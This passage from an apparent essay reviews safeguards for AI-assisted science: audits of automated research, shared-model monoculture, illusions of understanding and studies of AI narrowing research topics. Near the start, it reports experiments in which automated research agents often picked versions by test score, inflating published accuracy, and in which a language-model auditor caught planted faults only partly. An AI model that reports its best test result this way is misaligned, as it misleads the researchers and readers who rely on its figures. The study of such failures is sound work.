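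Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project, ranked by how well they did in training and validation, and then reversed the test scores so that the worst version had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst version with the original scores, but chose it 49% of the time with the reversed scores. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score makes the published accuracy too high, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

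Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for four kinds of fault, using 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty:

| Evidence given to the auditor | Accuracy | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished paper | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code improved accuracy most for leaks of test data into training, from 45.5% to 80%. The comparison does not show whether the logs or the code helped more.

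An accuracy of 74% is still too low for automatic rejection. If 10 of every 100 papers have a fault, the auditor will flag about 8 of them, along with 27 of the 90 sound papers. A person would then have to check all 35 flagged papers to find the 8 faulty ones.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for automated research. Their test probably shows how well such records work at their best, because they planted some of the faults and edited the logs to match. If a log omits a step, an auditor cannot use the log to detect it. The two research systems and the auditor date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

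### What each safeguard can catch

Explanations, records and independent checks catch different failures:

| Failure | Explanation of the model | Record of the work | Independent check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a shortcut | Can expose it, if the reader sees that the feature is irrelevant | Can expose it, if it shows how the data came together | Exposes it on cases where the shortcut fails |
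| The label differs from the target | Rarely exposes it, because the model has learned the label correctly | Shows how someone defined the label | Exposes it, if the check measures the target |
| Someone reported the best of many attempts | No | Yes, if it is complete | Exposes the inflated figure, but not the reason |
| Someone replaced or trimmed the data | No | Yes, if it is complete | Only if the check uses the intended data |
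| A good candidate gets a low score | Can expose a consistent penalty, such as one on a protein family | No | Only if someone tests rejected candidates |

An explanation is most useful when it helps the laboratory choose what to test. If a heat map suggests that the score depends on a surface loop, the laboratory can make ten designs with the loop and ten without it, and measure their binding. If the heat map is misleading, the laboratory loses only those 20 tests. Liu and Yang recommend the same order for audits, in which the language model proposes problems and a program checks each one before a person reads it.

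The case for requiring an explanation is strongest where no independent check exists. When biologists sort cells into types that have no independent definition, no bench test can settle a disputed label, and doctors cannot withhold treatment to learn whether a warning was right. In such work, explanations and records are the main safeguards left. But the experiments with heat maps give little reason to think that adding a heat map makes an unchecked output safe to act on.

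## Many researchers relying on the same models

A laboratory that can't explain a model's output can still check it independently, often against another laboratory's study of the same question. But if both laboratories used the same model, an error in the model will appear in both studies, so their agreement is weak evidence that the output is correct.

### Five laboratories and one model

Suppose five laboratories each answer the same questions about whether proteins bind, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on one question in 100,000 (0.1⁵), but if they all take their answers from one model with the same error rate, all five are wrong on one question in ten.

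When laboratories use the same model, agreement between them is much weaker evidence than it would be if their models were independent. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time and a reader starts out thinking that binding is as likely as not. Five positive results from independent models raise the odds of binding to 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, but five from the same model raise them only to 9 to 1, the same as a single result. Sharing a model also removes the disagreements that would prompt laboratories to look again, which would occur on 41% of questions if the five models were independent.

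Using different models solves the problem only if the models fail on different cases. Suppose each laboratory has its own model, but 2% of proteins defeat all five models because their developers trained them on the same public database. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but all five are now wrong once in 50 questions:

| Source of the five answers | One laboratory wrong | All five wrong | Majority wrong |
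|---|---|---|---|
| Independent methods | 10% | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| Separate models with some shared failures | 10% | 2% | 2.5% |
| One shared model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One shared model, five times as accurate | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The last row shows why sharing a model can still make sense. A laboratory that acts on its own result does better with the accurate shared model than with its own method. But a field that compares results and goes with the majority does better with five independent methods than with the shared model, even though each method is mediocre.

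Laboratories that share a model also test fewer different candidates. In the earlier example of two equally good scores with independent errors, only about 13 designs appeared in both top-100 lists. Two laboratories using separate scores would therefore test about 187 different designs, while two using the same score would test the same 100 unless they agreed to divide the list. If the shared model underrated a good design, none of the laboratories relying on it would test that design.

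### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

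Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (In both cases the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which each extra pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor.) The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
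|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, they get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 they would get if both used their own evaluators. The firm that hires second bears the loss. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second evaluator might have noticed the mistake.

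The theorem requires two conditions. Take two independent, equally accurate rankings, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that one of them places first and second, and σ₁ the value of the other's first choice. The first condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

The first condition is that when the two rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second condition is that the firm hiring second does better if the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left over. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose and that leaves both worse off.

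The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other plausible models don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way to describe noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm did better using its rival's ranking than using an equally accurate independent one.

The loss is often small, about 0.4% in the table and about 4% in one of their examples, though they also construct cases in which the total value of the hires falls below zero. Both firms benefit if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there, but leaves open whether this holds in other models.

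The argument applies to laboratories that compete for candidates, for example to patent a drug molecule, but not to laboratories that repeat each other's experiments, since one laboratory's test doesn't stop another from testing the same protein. The danger for laboratories that repeat experiments is the shared error in the first example.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett worry that scientists may not notice such a loss of variety. Their 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describes three mistaken beliefs.

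- The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A biochemist whose model predicts binding with 97% accuracy may think she understands binding.
- The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is the belief that one is exploring every testable hypothesis, when one is exploring only those that AI tools can test. If a model can score a protein's shape but not how it behaves in a living cell, a field may forget that the second question is open.
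- The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint or can represent all standpoints, although it reflects its training data and its developers. A psychologist might replace human participants with a language model and assume that its answers represent everyone.

They connect the second and third illusions to two kinds of *scientific monoculture*. In a monoculture of knowing, one way of asking and answering questions crowds out the others, while in a monoculture of knowers, one standpoint crowds out other standpoints.

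Experiments have found the first illusion, though mostly in people who are not scientists. In one study that Messeri and Crockett cite, online participants who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well said that they understood it better, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet or answering test questions with AI help. The case for the other two illusions in AI-based science is mainly an argument about what is likely to happen.

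Messeri and Crockett accept that new tools always carry this risk and that some of these illusions are older than AI. In one of their examples, which involved no AI, questionnaires became more common and observations of behaviour rarer when online studies became popular in social science. They argue that AI makes the danger worse because scientists propose to use it at every stage of research, from choosing hypotheses to reviewing papers, and may trust it as a superhuman colleague. On their view, a more accurate model would not remove the problem and might increase it, because scientists would trust the model more.

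### Output and range of topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined whether AI narrows science by analysing 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked a sample of its results against experts' judgements. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total.

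Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The paper uses "times more" for the first two figures, but *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, a release from one co-author's university, the University of Chicago, gives them as "times as many".

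To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from a field, and calculated the *knowledge extent* of each group:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position of the group, so the knowledge extent is the distance from c to the farthest paper. After repeating the draw 1,000 times, they found that the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

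They also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier paper cite one another. Such links were 22% rarer when the earlier paper used AI. They take this as a sign that researchers crowd around popular results without building on each other's work. However, the papers citing any one AI paper covered slightly more ground, by 3.46%, than those citing one that didn't use AI.

### Why the association need not be causal

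Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences. The figures for individual scientists may partly reflect how the study identifies AI users. Its analysis of careers counts anyone who has published an AI paper as a user, and scientists who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose AI has no effect on output, each paper has a 1% chance of using it, and half of scientists publish 3 papers in some period while the other half publish 30. The AI users will then average about 1.9 times as many papers as the rest. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes a purely statistical explanation less likely but does not rule out differences in funding, ambition or later opportunities.

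The 4.63% is also a difference between two groups of papers, not a change in science from before AI to after it. The abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but a random sample of 1,000 papers from the whole collection would contain only about eight AI papers, too few to have much effect on the sample's range. AI could still narrow science as a whole by drawing scientists away from other topics, but the comparison does not measure that.

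Any specialised method might produce a similar result. Papers that use electron microscopes, for example, probably cover fewer topics than all other papers combined, because the microscopes suit only some questions. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers were concentrated where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding explained little. This fits their worry that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, but it also fits the harmless explanation that scientists use AI where it works. Comparing AI with another new method at a similar stage of adoption would help to distinguish the two explanations.

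### Newer evidence on narrowing

A second large study, *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), also found that research using AI was concentrated on fewer topics. It examined 227 million works in 46 fields and used a language model to separate works that used AI as a method from those that only mentioned it. Works that used AI received more citations and, in most fields, had a higher retraction rate. The two studies are not fully independent, because both took their papers from the OpenAlex catalogue and used a language model to sort them.

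Castro-Torres and colleagues also found a weakness in both studies. In about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS One*, they found AI methods in 2.1% by searching abstracts and in 7.6% by searching the full text. They did not check how many of the full-text matches were wrong, but studies based on abstracts probably count many papers that use AI as papers that don't.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares research ideas generated by AI systems with human papers from the same areas. The AI ideas covered 7.5% less ground, and the pattern held in all 12 broad fields except mathematics. The comparison is more direct evidence of what the systems propose, but it doesn't show which proposals scientists would pursue.

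The main evidence on the other side comes from *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure how much vocabulary differed between pairs of papers. The average difference hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began years before language models became widely available in late 2022. It also fell in the health and life sciences, and faster after 2022, but much of that came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. Removing 105 such phrases made the trend much steadier.

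This result is compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding. Bekkerman and colleagues looked at all papers, whether or not they used AI, and a small group of narrower papers would barely change the average. Their measure is also insensitive, since two randomly chosen papers share so little vocabulary that the value is always close to 1. It also cannot detect shared errors, because a thousand papers on different proteins could all depend on one structure predictor and share its errors.

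Individual papers can also be more original while researchers as a group study a narrower range of topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and is cited more, though the benefit depends on how researchers use AI. In theory, the narrowing could change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models by the economist Joshua Gans in which weak or moderate AI encourages incremental work by making familiar questions easier to study, while sufficiently capable AI encourages exploration. Most of Hao and colleagues' data come from before 2023, so their result may not hold for current systems.

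### What scientists want to check themselves

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about AI *agents*, systems that carry out research tasks with some independence. Many welcomed help with large datasets, code and paperwork, but several said they checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that find only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

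According to Ai2, scientists may also need to check which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. A correct-looking answer shows none of this. Ai2 groups the interviewees' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

The seventeen interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so they cannot represent scientists in general, and Ai2 develops such tools itself. The interviews are useful mainly as a list of what careful users want to see. None of the five headings directly covers whether other laboratories rely on the same model, so a scientist could check everything on the list and still publish a result with the same error as four others.

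### A record of decisions

Journals commonly ask researchers to disclose that they used AI. Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that disclosure does not reveal which choices the AI shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

In the protein laboratory, a disclosure might be "We used a machine-learning model to help select designs." The laboratory could also record which model and version it used, and that it ranked 10,000 designs, tested the top 100 and rejected the rest untested. It could add that the biochemist saw a sticky patch on candidate 37 but approved the design because of its score. Readers would then know how strongly the laboratory had selected on the score, and where an expert had followed the score despite a concern.

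Records from many laboratories would also help readers judge agreement between studies. If five agreeing studies all relied on the same version of one model, a reviewer could count them as one result, with odds of 9 to 1 instead of 59,000 to 1. If they relied on two models with independent errors, the odds would be 81 to 1. This would require laboratories to publish their records and describe their models in the same way.

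A decision record would not show whether the model was right or why it gave a certain score. It would also miss influences that the researcher did not notice. If the high score made the biochemist look less carefully at candidate 37, she might honestly record that she saw nothing wrong with it. Keeping the record during the work prevents her from reconstructing her reasons after the results are in, but the record cannot show what she would have decided without the model.

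A record of which products were used would not always reveal a shared error. Two products with different names may run on the same model or have the same training data, and a laboratory that buys a proprietary product may have no way to find out.
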